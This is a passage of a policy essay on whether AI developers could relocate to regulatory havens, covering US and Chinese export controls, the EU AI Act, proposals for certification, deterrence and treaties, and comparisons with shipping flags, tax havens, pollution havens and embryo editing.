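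The export-control route has legal problems of its own. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter requiring a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters for chip sales to China, but Just Security calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026), the order raised questions about whether the government can dictate who uses an AI system. The department withdrew the order after 18 days.

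Legal uncertainty probably favours the government in the short run. Unless a judge suspended the order early, the company could not move while it argued its case, and its foreign landlords, lenders and suppliers would have to decide whether to wait. Even if the company eventually won, the deal might already have collapsed.

A different weakness in the political side of the argument is its assumption that the government wants to keep the company. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, which shows that parts of a government can treat a leading developer as an opponent. But even a government that distrusts a developer has little reason to let it leave, because the developer would take its models with it and be harder to control abroad. The June order fits this pattern, because the Commerce Department kept Anthropic's models from foreigners after the Pentagon had shut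 the company out.

A government that disliked the whole industry might not use any of these powers. If voters blamed data centres for their electricity bills and AI for lost jobs, a president might be glad to see a developer go. Redwood's evidence of political will comes mostly from officials who want the United States to lead in AI, so it would count for much less under a government without that goal.

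### China's controls on technology exports

Chinese developers face different barriers. China has long kept a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, and companies need a licence to export a restricted one. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The ministries took comments until 15 November.

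The draft treats a model very differently depending on how it is taken abroad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) and Chinese state media outlet Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) report the details, as do the commerce ministry's answers to reporters in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026).

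| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an app, website or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| Installs a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad | An export that needs a licence |
| Exports restricted technology to a data centre that it builds and runs abroad | Eligible for an automatic licence |
| Releases restricted technology as open source | Eligible for an automatic licence |
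| Exports the core technology of a model trained on key sensitive national data | Prohibited |

Until the new catalogue takes effect, MOFCOM requires companies to register before exporting any of the listed technologies. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or makes a foreign entity its owner or actual controller. The last condition covers companies that move legal control abroad without moving staff or hardware, which the American definition of an export largely does not cover. A Chinese founder who put a Singaporean company in control of the firm's technology would have to register even if every engineer and chip stayed in Shanghai. Beijing's reversal of the sale of Manus, an AI start-up, to the American company Meta reflected a similar concern about foreigners gaining control.

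Registration has not been much of an obstacle so far. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese developers, had completed it within six days of the announcement, according to an account affiliated with state media cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The draft would also make it fairly easy for a Chinese company to build a data centre abroad, provided it ran the site itself. The draft seems designed to keep Chinese technology under Chinese ownership wherever the computing happens. A developer could therefore put much of its hardware abroad with Beijing's approval, but would find it much harder to become a foreign company.

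### Keeping a developer and restraining it

If Redwood Research is right, American frontier companies will remain subject to American law for the foreseeable future. They also could no longer credibly threaten to relocate, a threat Redwood says they have used before to prevent regulation. Legislators could then pass a safety law without much fear that the largest developers would leave.

States that can keep their developers at home may still choose not to restrain them, and some of the reasons for keeping developers are also reasons not to slow them down. An official who wants the United States to dominate AI may block every departure and still oppose limits on training. China could likewise stop its developers from leaving while encouraging them to catch up. Both countries would then have unrestrained frontier projects, even though neither had lost a developer to a haven.

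The same powers would also stop a company from leaving for good reasons. A president who can freeze the foreign payments of a developer fleeing a safety inspection can also freeze those of a developer that has refused to let the government use its models for mass surveillance. Without a credible threat to leave, a company that had refused would have to rely on the courts, Congress or public opinion.

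## The view that other states can close havens

If a home state lets a developer leave, other countries can still act against the haven, but some methods need much more cooperation than others. The European Union can set rules for its own market on its own authority, but it would need other countries' help to cut off a haven's supply of chips. A worldwide halt on dangerous training would need the cooperation of both the United States and China.

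### Rules on what developers may sell

Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends mainly on where people buy or use an AI system. Article 2 covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is roughly the company that develops the system and offers it under its own name. The article also covers systems that run entirely abroad if their output is used in the EU. If a recruitment agency in Dubai uses an AI system on local servers to rank applicants for a job in Lyon, the Act applies because the ranking is used in the EU.

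Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, look for ways that companies could get around the Act without breaking it. They say it applies to foreign providers in order to protect people in the EU and to hold foreign and European providers to the same rules. Foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The paper cites an estimate that bringing a system into compliance costs up to €400,000, while the heaviest fines, for banned uses of AI, are €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide revenue. Providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent, whichever is higher, so a developer with €10 billion in revenue would risk a €300 million fine, and moving to a haven would not reduce it.

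Copyright is harder to enforce across borders, because courts normally apply their country's copyright law only to copying done there. A developer could do its copying wherever the law allows it and sell the finished model elsewhere. The EU AI Act tries to prevent this by attaching duties to the sale. Under Article 53, anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring owners' opt-outs from data mining. The provider must also publish a summary of its training material. Recital 106 in the Act's preamble states that the copyright duty applies wherever the training took place, so that nobody gains an advantage in Europe by training under weaker rules.

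Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding by themselves, so a developer could dispute how far the duty extends. The duty is also owed to the regulator, so a photographer whose pictures a company copied in a haven would still have to find a court willing to treat that copying as an infringement.

Getty Images, the picture agency, ran into this problem in Britain. It sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for training on millions of its photographs. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped the training claim because it could not show that any of the training had happened in the United Kingdom. It kept a narrower claim that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court rejected that claim in November 2025. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model,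 could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights neither store nor reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over images that carried its watermark, and the judge later gave it permission to appeal on the copyright point.

Stability's British headquarters made no difference to the training claim, because the claim depended on where the copying took place. On this reading of British law, a developer can avoid liability for training by renting servers abroad, without moving its staff or its legal seat. The EU's approach is stronger because a regulator only has to show that the provider failed to meet a condition for selling in Europe, not that the copying was illegal where it happened.

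### Developers with nothing to sell

A rule on sales in a market does not bind a developer that sells nothing there. An investment firm might train a powerful model in a haven and use it only to trade with its own money. A frontier developer might keep its best model private for a year and use it to design the next one. According to the Act's preamble, a model used for purely internal processes does not count as being on the market, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

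The Act also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues worry that companies will stretch this exemption, and point to Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exception to the international rules on whaling. The Act does not cover military projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds similar exclusions for defence and national security in many of the countries it covers, and notes that the rules for such projects are often unpublished. A host government could therefore exempt a project from most civilian AI law by running it as a defence programme.

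Other states have less control over models with publicly released weights. A developer that publishes a model for free download may still be placing it on the EU market, although the EU AI Act excuses open-source developers from some duties. But a developer with no staff, property or revenue in Europe can ignore a fine, and blocking its website achieves little once other people have copied the file. European authorities could still act against companies that build the model into their own products, but they would have much more trouble finding someone who ran it privately.

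Some companies may not need a haven. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar plants that fell outside the legal definition. Yew and colleagues suspect that AI companies will try something similar, for example by having an employee approve each of a system's recommendations so that they can argue the system is not autonomous. If that worked, it would be far cheaper than moving a data centre.

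There is a good argument that sales rules can influence commercial developers in the long run, because frontier training is too expensive for a company with no customers. Investors pay for enormous data centres because they expect large sales, and a developer shut out of Europe would sell less. The argument is much weaker for a government-funded project, and sales rules do not help with harm that occurs before release. Regulators could demand auditable records of how a model was trained, as Marwala proposes, but they would see those records only when the developer applied to sell the model, after training had ended.

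### Certifying countries

A broader proposal would make a whole country's trade depend on how well it supervises its developers. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Their twelve authors include researchers from Oxford, Stanford and Columbia and two from Microsoft. The scheme would work as follows:

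1. Participating states agree on minimum standards for overseeing frontier AI.
2. Each state's own regulator applies the standards to developers on its territory. States without enough expertise can ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.
3. The organisation checks whether each state's oversight is good enough and, if so, certifies the state.
4. Participating states ban imports of goods that have AI from an uncertified state anywhere in their supply chains. They can also restrict exports of specialised chips to such states.
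5. After a transition period, a state has to adopt these trade restrictions itself to be certified.

The last step addresses a common weakness of international sanctions, which is that each country would like the others to enforce them while its own companies keep trading with the haven. Under this scheme, a country that kept trading could lose its certification and face the same restrictions, so states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

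Leaving inspections to national regulators also means that a country with leading developers would not have to let foreign inspectors look through the developers' secrets, which it would be reluctant to do. National regulators can respond faster to a violation as well.

The import ban would reach some of the internal uses that the AI Act misses. If a factory in a haven privately used an uncertified model to design brakes, participating states would refuse the brakes even though nobody had sold them the model. The ban would be hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell from a brake disc which software designed it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that global supply chains can make AI products nearly inscrutable to regulators unless they can rely on each other's standards. Restrictions on chips look easier to enforce, since chips are physical objects from a few suppliers.

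### Planes, ships and dirty money

The proposal borrows from three existing bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards and audits how well governments supervise their airlines. Individual countries impose the penalties. The United States, for instance, can bar airlines from adding American routes if their home country supervises them poorly. The International Maritime Organization sets standards for ships. Flag states are supposed to enforce them, and inspections in foreign ports provide a second check. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier.

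The task force is the closest match, because its lists can hurt a country that never agreed to its standards. But its poor record against money laundering, which Nussbaum warns about, makes it an awkward precedent. Supporters of certification can answer that a frontier data centre is much harder to hide than a bank transfer. That answer applies to large training runs but not to the small operators who worry Nussbaum most.

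Whether certification would deter a host depends heavily on which states join. Without certification, a small state gains from hosting a developer when its revenue *R* is greater than *sH*, its share of the worldwide harm. With certification, the state also loses trade. Let *X* be what it would lose if every other country cut off its AI-related trade, and *m* the proportion of that trade that goes to participating states. The state then gains from hosting only if *R* > *sH* + *mX*.

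The same invented state earned $200 million from its developer and suffered $10 million of harm, a net gain of $190 million. If a complete cut-off would cost it $300 million and participating states account for 60 per cent of its trade, the restrictions cost $180 million and hosting is still slightly profitable. At 70 per cent they cost $210 million, and the state does better to turn the developer away. The restrictions could therefore fail against this host if a few large trading partners did not take part.

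The absence of the United States and China matters most. American and Chinese companies manage nearly all the world's AI compute, so restrictions on chips and rented servers would be weak without the two countries' participation. Both countries also host frontier developers, so if either refused certification, participating states would have to ban a great deal of useful technology or abandon their own rule.

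Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries and expanding it. They also expect help from industry, because companies under strict rules at home want their foreign competitors to face the same rules. American industry supported the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly for this reason. But American frontier developers are not yet subject to a licensing law, so for now they have more reason to oppose an international standard than to ask for one.

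Little has come of the proposal so far. It called for a global summit to set milestones, followed within six months by agreement on the organisation's structure. The British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States and China both signed its declaration, but the summit did not create a certifying body. Harack argued for the idea again in March 2024, in a set of slides titled *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. Researchers still cite the proposal, for example in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that recommends a conditional treaty.

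Later research also supports some parts of the scheme more than others. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists regulatory arbitrage as one of four reasons for states to cooperate. It finds strong benefits from cooperation on overseeing compute providers and evaluating models, but lower or mixed benefits from cooperation on chip distribution. A developer in a haven could rent computing power from a foreign provider, so overseeing those providers may matter as much as controlling where the chips go.

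### Threats of sabotage

Trade restrictions take time to work, and a government that feared an imminent catastrophe might not wait. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that powerful states will sabotage any project that seems about to give a rival dominance through superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the rival lost control of such a system, every country would be in danger. If it kept control, it could dominate the others. The authors expect states to respond in stages:

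- spying on the developer's staff, messages and facilities;
- secretly corrupting its training runs or making its chips fail;
- openly attacking its data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons;
- physically attacking those sites;
- threatening targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and says it is describing a situation rather than recommending attacks. It argues that the standoff needs no treaty, as long as governments share the recognition that their projects are vulnerable. This partly avoids the problem of getting the United States and China to sign an agreement.

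Moving abroad would not protect a developer from such threats. Data centres above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long. A small host state would also have less power to retaliate than the United States or China, which might make it an easier target.

However, the strategy was not designed for havens, and no chapter covers developers that relocate. It deals with two sorts of opponent. Threats of sabotage are meant for rival powers. For "rogue actors", a term that covers terrorists and "small pariah states", it recommends cutting off access to chips and dangerous models. Sellers of advanced chips would need licences that name the recipient, inspectors would check that the chips were still where they were supposed to be, and the chips could shut down if taken across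 a border without authorisation.

A friendly country that hosts an American developer, using chips it bought legally, fits neither category. China might consider the project American and threaten it anyway, so the move would have changed little. The United States would have a harder decision, since it would be threatening a partner over a project owned by its own citizens. Sabotage would not make sense against most of the havens that Nussbaum and others describe, because nobody is likely to attack a data centre over its tenant's avoidance of copyright law.

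*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as promising but raises serious objections to it. Sabotage could escalate into military conflict, and sabotage would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, which would make the standoff very unstable.

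Hendrycks and colleagues address some of this. They want governments to agree in advance on what each stage of escalation means, build data centres far from cities, and prepare better cyberattacks so they don't need to use missiles. They also intend the standoff to be temporary, giving states time to set up inspections and eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. These measures would reduce the danger between two governments that talk regularly, but they offer less reassurance to a small host state that has no part in those talks and may not know what the developer it hosts is training.

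### A treaty that covers non-members

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty that deals with outsiders much more directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt dangerous AI development everywhere. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, somewhat less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Members would have to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared, monitored facility.

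Article I commits members to help with, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence "by and within non-Party states and jurisdictions". It also allows only members to own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips. The coalition would therefore regard a state that stayed out to become a haven as having given up any right to the chips it needed.

| Issue | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
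|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Members normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to non-members | Non-members may still rent monitored chips located in member states |
| Work split between countries | Members may not fund, host, supervise or supply prohibited research | No article stops a researcher from emigrating to a non-member |
| Detection | Members may gather intelligence on non-members and are encouraged to cooperate | They have no duty to do so, and non-members have not agreed to inspections |
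| Force | If other pressure fails, a member may sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment | The member decides for itself, and the coalition's council reviews the action |
| Leaving the treaty | A state gives 12 months' notice and surrenders its large chip clusters | A state that refuses can only be threatened or forced |

The provision on split work addresses a case much like Nussbaum's imagined firm. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. If all three countries were members, each would have to stop its own part of the work. If only one or two were members, the others could continue, but they would need a source of chips and expertise.

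The omission of emigration is serious because the treaty depends on stopping research as well as large training runs. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But better methods have historically cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three more years at that rate, the same sixteen chips could reach the same ability in about 27 days. A non-member with modest equipment and good researchers could therefore become dangerous without buying more chips. The draft suggests monitoring where former AI researchers work and offers asylum to whistleblowers, but neither measure would stop a determined researcher from emigrating.

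The article on force requires "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence. Except in an emergency, it also calls for sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before force is used. It forbids using the threat as an excuse for conquest or regime change. A host might still doubt these assurances. The draft defines any unauthorised AI development above the treaty's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a government hosting a commercial model of 2025's size could become a legitimate target. The council that would review an attack initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself.

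Scher and colleagues argue that explicit threats make force less likely to be needed, because a host that knows the consequences can avoid them. This argument holds only if the host believes that members would go to war over a data centre, and if members agree on how to interpret the evidence. Even if threats make force less likely, they may displace such projects rather than end them.

### Getting Washington and Beijing to agree

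The draft acknowledges that its central condition was not met as of mid-2025, because neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. It estimates that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years before the next competitor reached the same point. These rough estimates suggest that small havens would become the main problem only after the two largest powers had stopped.

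Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that the United States and China would stop voluntarily, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Scher and colleagues respond with intrusive verification. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any training run above 10²² operations, and each country would keep its own intelligence effort. They also propose reaching the full treaty in stages, beginning with a joint declaration and exchanges of information. This is a reasonable answer to cheating, but it does not give either government a reason to want the treaty. For that, Scher and colleagues rely on leaders coming to share their view of the danger.

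Agreement among the great powers has not always stopped other states from getting nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and acquired them anyway. North Korea left the treaty and built them despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues accept the comparison and say that a single failure of this kind could be fatal with superintelligence.

Supporters of this view have more confidence in controlling chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. A coalition that controlled those two companies' sales could deny most would-be havens new equipment. China is the main exception, because it is developing its own chip industry. If it stayed outside the coalition, it could supply a haven or train the models itself.

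## Whether lax rules drew firms in shipping, tax, heavy industry and biomedicine

Shipowners have put most of the world's merchant fleet under foreign flags, and multinational companies book about a third of their foreign profits in tax havens. Factories have moved abroad much less in response to strict environmental rules at home. The difference matters because people who expect AI havens to form assume that weaker rules can draw developers abroad. In biomedicine, small teams of experts have looked for a country that would allow what their own forbids. A group of AI researchers may resemble these teams more than it resembles a shipping company or a steelmaker.

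### Ships under foreign flags

On 1 January 2026, the world's merchant ships had a carrying capacity of 2.5 billion deadweight tons. Of this, 447 million tons was under Liberia's flag, 350 million under Panama's and 318 million under the Marshall Islands', according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. These three countries have about ten million people between them and register roughly 44 per cent of the world's capacity. All three run open registers, which accept ships with foreign owners.

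Shipowning and shipbuilding have not moved to the flag states along with registration. Greek, Chinese and Japanese companies own the largest fleets, and shipyards in China, South Korea and Japan built 91 per cent of the tonnage completed in 2025. UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) found that 70 per cent of the world's capacity flew a foreign flag at the start of that year. The share was 88 per cent for Greek owners and 84 per cent for Japanese owners.

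Indonesian owners kept 88 per cent of their capacity under the Indonesian flag. Indonesia reserves shipping between its islands for Indonesian-flagged vessels, which probably explains much of this. Changing flags is cheap for a shipowner only if the new flag still gives access to customers.

These figures cannot show how much of the attraction is lax safety rules, because open registers also offer low taxes and let owners hire cheaper crews from anywhere in the world. An owner might register a safe ship in Liberia to save on wages.

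International law has done little to stop the practice. Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships. It also requires a "genuine link" between the ship and the state but does not define the term. A second UN convention, agreed in 1986, was meant to clarify this by requiring a flag state's citizens to take part in owning or crewing its ships, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect.

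In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled on the requirement of a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state. Guinea had seized the *Saiga*, an oil tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and argued that the ship had no genuine link to that country. The tribunal ruled that the requirement exists to make flag states supervise their ships properly, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. A state that suspects poor supervision can report it to the flag state, which must then investigate. A similar rule for AI developers would need a measurable test, such as a minimum share of staff or compute in the state of registration, to have more effect.

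### Inspections in foreign ports

Other states had more success inspecting ships than arguing about registration. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, 27 maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships that call at their ports, whatever flag they fly. Officers can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, or ban it from the region's ports. The Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 16,474 inspections, 688 detentions and 19 bans in 2025.

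The authorities also use three years of results to sort flags into white, grey and black lists. The rates below are calculated from the published counts for 2023 to 2025.

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
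| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The three largest open registers are all on the white list, although their ships are detained more often than Norway's. These registers have a commercial reason to stay on the list. A ship can qualify as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag is on the white list and has been audited by the International Maritime Organization. Owners lose money whenever a ship is held in port, so a register with a bad record becomes less attractive to owners of valuable ships.

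Panama shows how this pressure can work. Its maritime authority found that bulk carriers, general cargo ships and tankers more than 15 years old accounted for over 70 per cent of detentions between 2023 and mid-2025, according to the trade paper Lloyd's List. Panama then introduced age limits and removed ships linked to sanctions evasion, and its fleet shrank by 1.9 per cent. Lloyd's List reported that Panama was still on the Paris grey list, but the annual report published in June 2026 puts it on the white list. It qualified narrowly, with 338 detentions against a limit of 369 for its number of inspections.

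The effect of inspections on shipping as a whole is harder to judge. The black list has shrunk to ten flags, from 14 in 2018 according to Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Annual Report 2018 Published*. But the overall detention rate rose from 2.94 per cent in 2020 to 4.18 per cent in 2025, and the Paris authorities could not find a single cause. Inspectors also target ships that look risky, so the detention rates overstate the share of ships that are unsafe.

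Some owners respond by changing flags again. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, followed 7,500 vessels over six years and modelled changes of flag together with changes of classification society, the private body that certifies a ship's condition. Ships in relatively bad condition and ships that had changed before were more likely to change both. This is good evidence that lax registers attract the worst ships, but it does not show that inspections caused the changes, since an owner may sell an old ship to someone who prefers a different flag anyway.

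The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, gave the five largest open registers no more than one negative mark on 19 measures, according to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026). The ITF, a federation of transport workers' unions, says flags of convenience dominate the worst performers. The detention figures fit both claims, because the large registers do fairly well while several small ones do very badly.

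Port inspections therefore removed much of the advantage a large register could gain from tolerating unsafe ships, but the registers stayed in business because they still offered savings on tax and wages. If the markets where AI developers sell demanded safety tests, a haven might similarly use cheap power and low taxes to attract developers that passed them.

The regular inspections also miss substandard ships that sail through European waters without calling at a port. Market rules leave a similar gap for AI models used only internally.

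### Profits without offices

A multinational can move profits even more easily than a shipowner can move a ship's registration. A company that makes chairs in Germany can sell them cheaply to its subsidiary in a tax haven, which resells them at full price and records the profit. The subsidiary can also lend money to the German company and collect the interest. Or the company can transfer a patent, trademark or algorithm to the haven and have its other subsidiaries pay to use it.

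Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated how much profit companies move this way. They compared foreign-owned and local firms within each haven. Let *π_f* be the profit that foreign-owned firms record for each dollar of wages, *π_l* the same ratio for local firms, and *W* the total wages that the foreign-owned firms pay. The estimate of shifted profit is

(*π_f* − *π_l*) × *W*.

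In Ireland in 2015, foreign-owned firms recorded about $8 of profit for each dollar of wages, while local firms recorded about 50 cents. Tørsløv and colleagues counted foreign-owned firms' profit above the local ratio as shifted. For example, if those firms paid $10 billion in wages and recorded $80 billion in profit, the local ratio would account for $5 billion and the other $75 billion would count as shifted. The researchers estimated that companies shifted $616 billion to all havens in 2015, or 36 per cent of the profits they made outside their headquarters countries.

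Tørsløv and colleagues found that differences in machinery and other capital could explain at most a tenth of the gap in profitability between foreign and local firms in havens. Research also explains little of it, since only 8 per cent of the research staff employed by American companies' foreign subsidiaries worked in havens in 2014. Multinationals also don't seem to be better businesses in general, since foreign firms were slightly less profitable than local ones in countries that are not havens. A separate estimate, based on unusually large payments into havens for services and interest, came to a similar total.

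Gidron, Wier and Zucman estimate in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023* that the share has stayed high, at 34 per cent in 2023 compared with 4 per cent in 1975. Companies shifted $1,038 billion in 2023, of which Ireland received $184 billion, the Netherlands $164 billion and Singapore $132 billion. The figures before 2015 are rougher because they assume that American companies always accounted for about half of the total.

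Jobs have moved much less than profits. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, collects figures on large multinationals and compares "investment hubs" with other countries. These hubs are places with very large amounts of foreign investment for the size of their economies. In 2022 they had 18 per cent of the companies' profits and 12 per cent of their tangible assets, such as buildings and equipment, but only 4 per cent of their employees, according to *OECD CbCR Data Reveal Persistent BEPS Practices in 2022* (Asmadeus, 2025). In an earlier edition of the figures, the hubs had 29 per cent of profits, 15 per cent of tangible assets and 4 per cent of employees, according to International Tax Review's *MNEs shift profits to low-tax jurisdictions despite BEPS*.

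The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, objected that an early version of the profit-shifting study, which put the share at 40 per cent, confused ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion through rogue ones. The criticism is fair as applied to the word "haven", since the Netherlands and Singapore have large economies of their own. It matters less here, because lawful competition can draw activity away just as well as evasion can.

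Tax changes in a company's home country also affect how much profit it moves to havens. The United States cut its corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 per cent in 2018 and added measures against profit shifting. By 2023, the share of foreign profits that American companies moved to havens had fallen from more than half to 41 per cent, while the share for companies based elsewhere had risen from 27 to 31 per cent. Gidron and colleagues warn that these trends do not prove cause and effect, but the contrast suggests that the American changes had some influence.

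A developer could use this method today by transferring ownership of a model to an Irish subsidiary and booking the income there while the weights stay on servers in Texas. This would lower its tax bill but would not free it from safety rules in Texas.

### Factories and environmental rules

The pollution haven hypothesis is the idea that dirty industries move to countries with weak environmental rules. Taylor, in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, calls it one of the most hotly debated predictions in international economics. Strictly, the hypothesis is that differences in environmental rules are the main reason polluting industries settle where they do. It is easily confused with a weaker claim, the pollution haven *effect*, which is that stricter rules at home push some production abroad. Researchers have found much better evidence for the effect than for the hypothesis.

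Early studies often found that stricter rules had no effect, and some found that heavily regulated industries exported more. Levinson and Taylor, in *Unmasking the pollution haven effect*, doubted that stricter rules could have no effect and looked for flaws in the methods. One problem is that pollution control costs and trade influence each other. If the dirtiest American factories close and their customers switch to imports, the surviving factories are cleaner and spend less on pollution control. Imports then rise while measured costs fall, so regulation doesn't appear to have increased imports.

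Levinson and Taylor corrected for such problems in data on American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports rose most in the industries where pollution-control costs had risen most. In the 20 industries hit hardest, the rules accounted for more than half of the total increase in trade. The effect was large, but it applied to a small part of the economy, and Canada and Mexico are the easiest countries for American firms to trade with.

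*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), a research review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, concluded that strict environmental rules have small but measurable effects on trade, jobs and where companies put plants, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. Transport costs, nearby customers, skilled workers and existing investments matter much more. Dechezleprêtre and Sato had earlier found that when the gap in energy prices between two countries widens by 10 per cent, imports into the more expensive country rise by only about 0.2 per cent.

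Results also vary with how researchers approach the question. Because earlier studies of foreign investment had disagreed so much, Rezza (2015), in *A meta-analysis of FDI and environmental regulations*, compared published and unpublished studies to find out whether their designs affected their conclusions. An average across all industries can hide large movements in a few. Ederington, Levinson and Minier pointed out in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005) that the industries with the highest pollution-control costs are often the least able to move. A cement works, for example, has to be near its limestone and its customers.

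Stricter rules in one country can shift work to existing plants in another without firms having to move their own, as happened with lead recycling. In 2009 the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air, which mainly affected plants that recycle car batteries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* found that lead levels near the American plants fell sharply and exports of used batteries to Mexico rose. Mexican recycling plants increased production, and the health of babies born within two miles of them got worse.

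This is probably the most useful industrial case for AI, because a developer facing limits on training at home could likewise rent computing power abroad if a foreign data centre had enough spare chips.

### A search for permission after a ban

Some biomedical rules forbid an activity altogether, which gives the people who want to do it a stronger reason to leave than environmental rules, which usually make production more expensive. These people may also need only a small laboratory and a few skilled colleagues to do it elsewhere.

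Since December 2015 the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical trials, from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. Preventive, a start-up in San Francisco, wants to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had been looking for places where it could do this legally, including the United Arab Emirates. The report does not establish that Preventive has a working clinic abroad.

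Preventive had few countries to choose from. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) found relevant policies in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and no country explicitly permitted the practice. A company could still look for a country with no clear rule, but it would risk a change in the law once the work became public. China had no clear rule in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

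In an earlier case, John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, treated a woman who carried a fatal disease of the mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. His team moved genetic material from her egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria and fertilised it. The American ban stopped them from using the embryo in the United States, so they transferred it to the mother in Mexico. Zhang told *New Scientist* that Mexico had "no rules". A boy was born in April 2016.

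The team did much of the technical work in New York and needed Mexico only for the step that was forbidden in the United States. In August 2017 the Food and Drug Administration told Zhang that he could not legally carry out such research in the United States or export the embryos. The letter may have discouraged him from doing it again, but it came more than a year after the birth, too late to prevent the first case.

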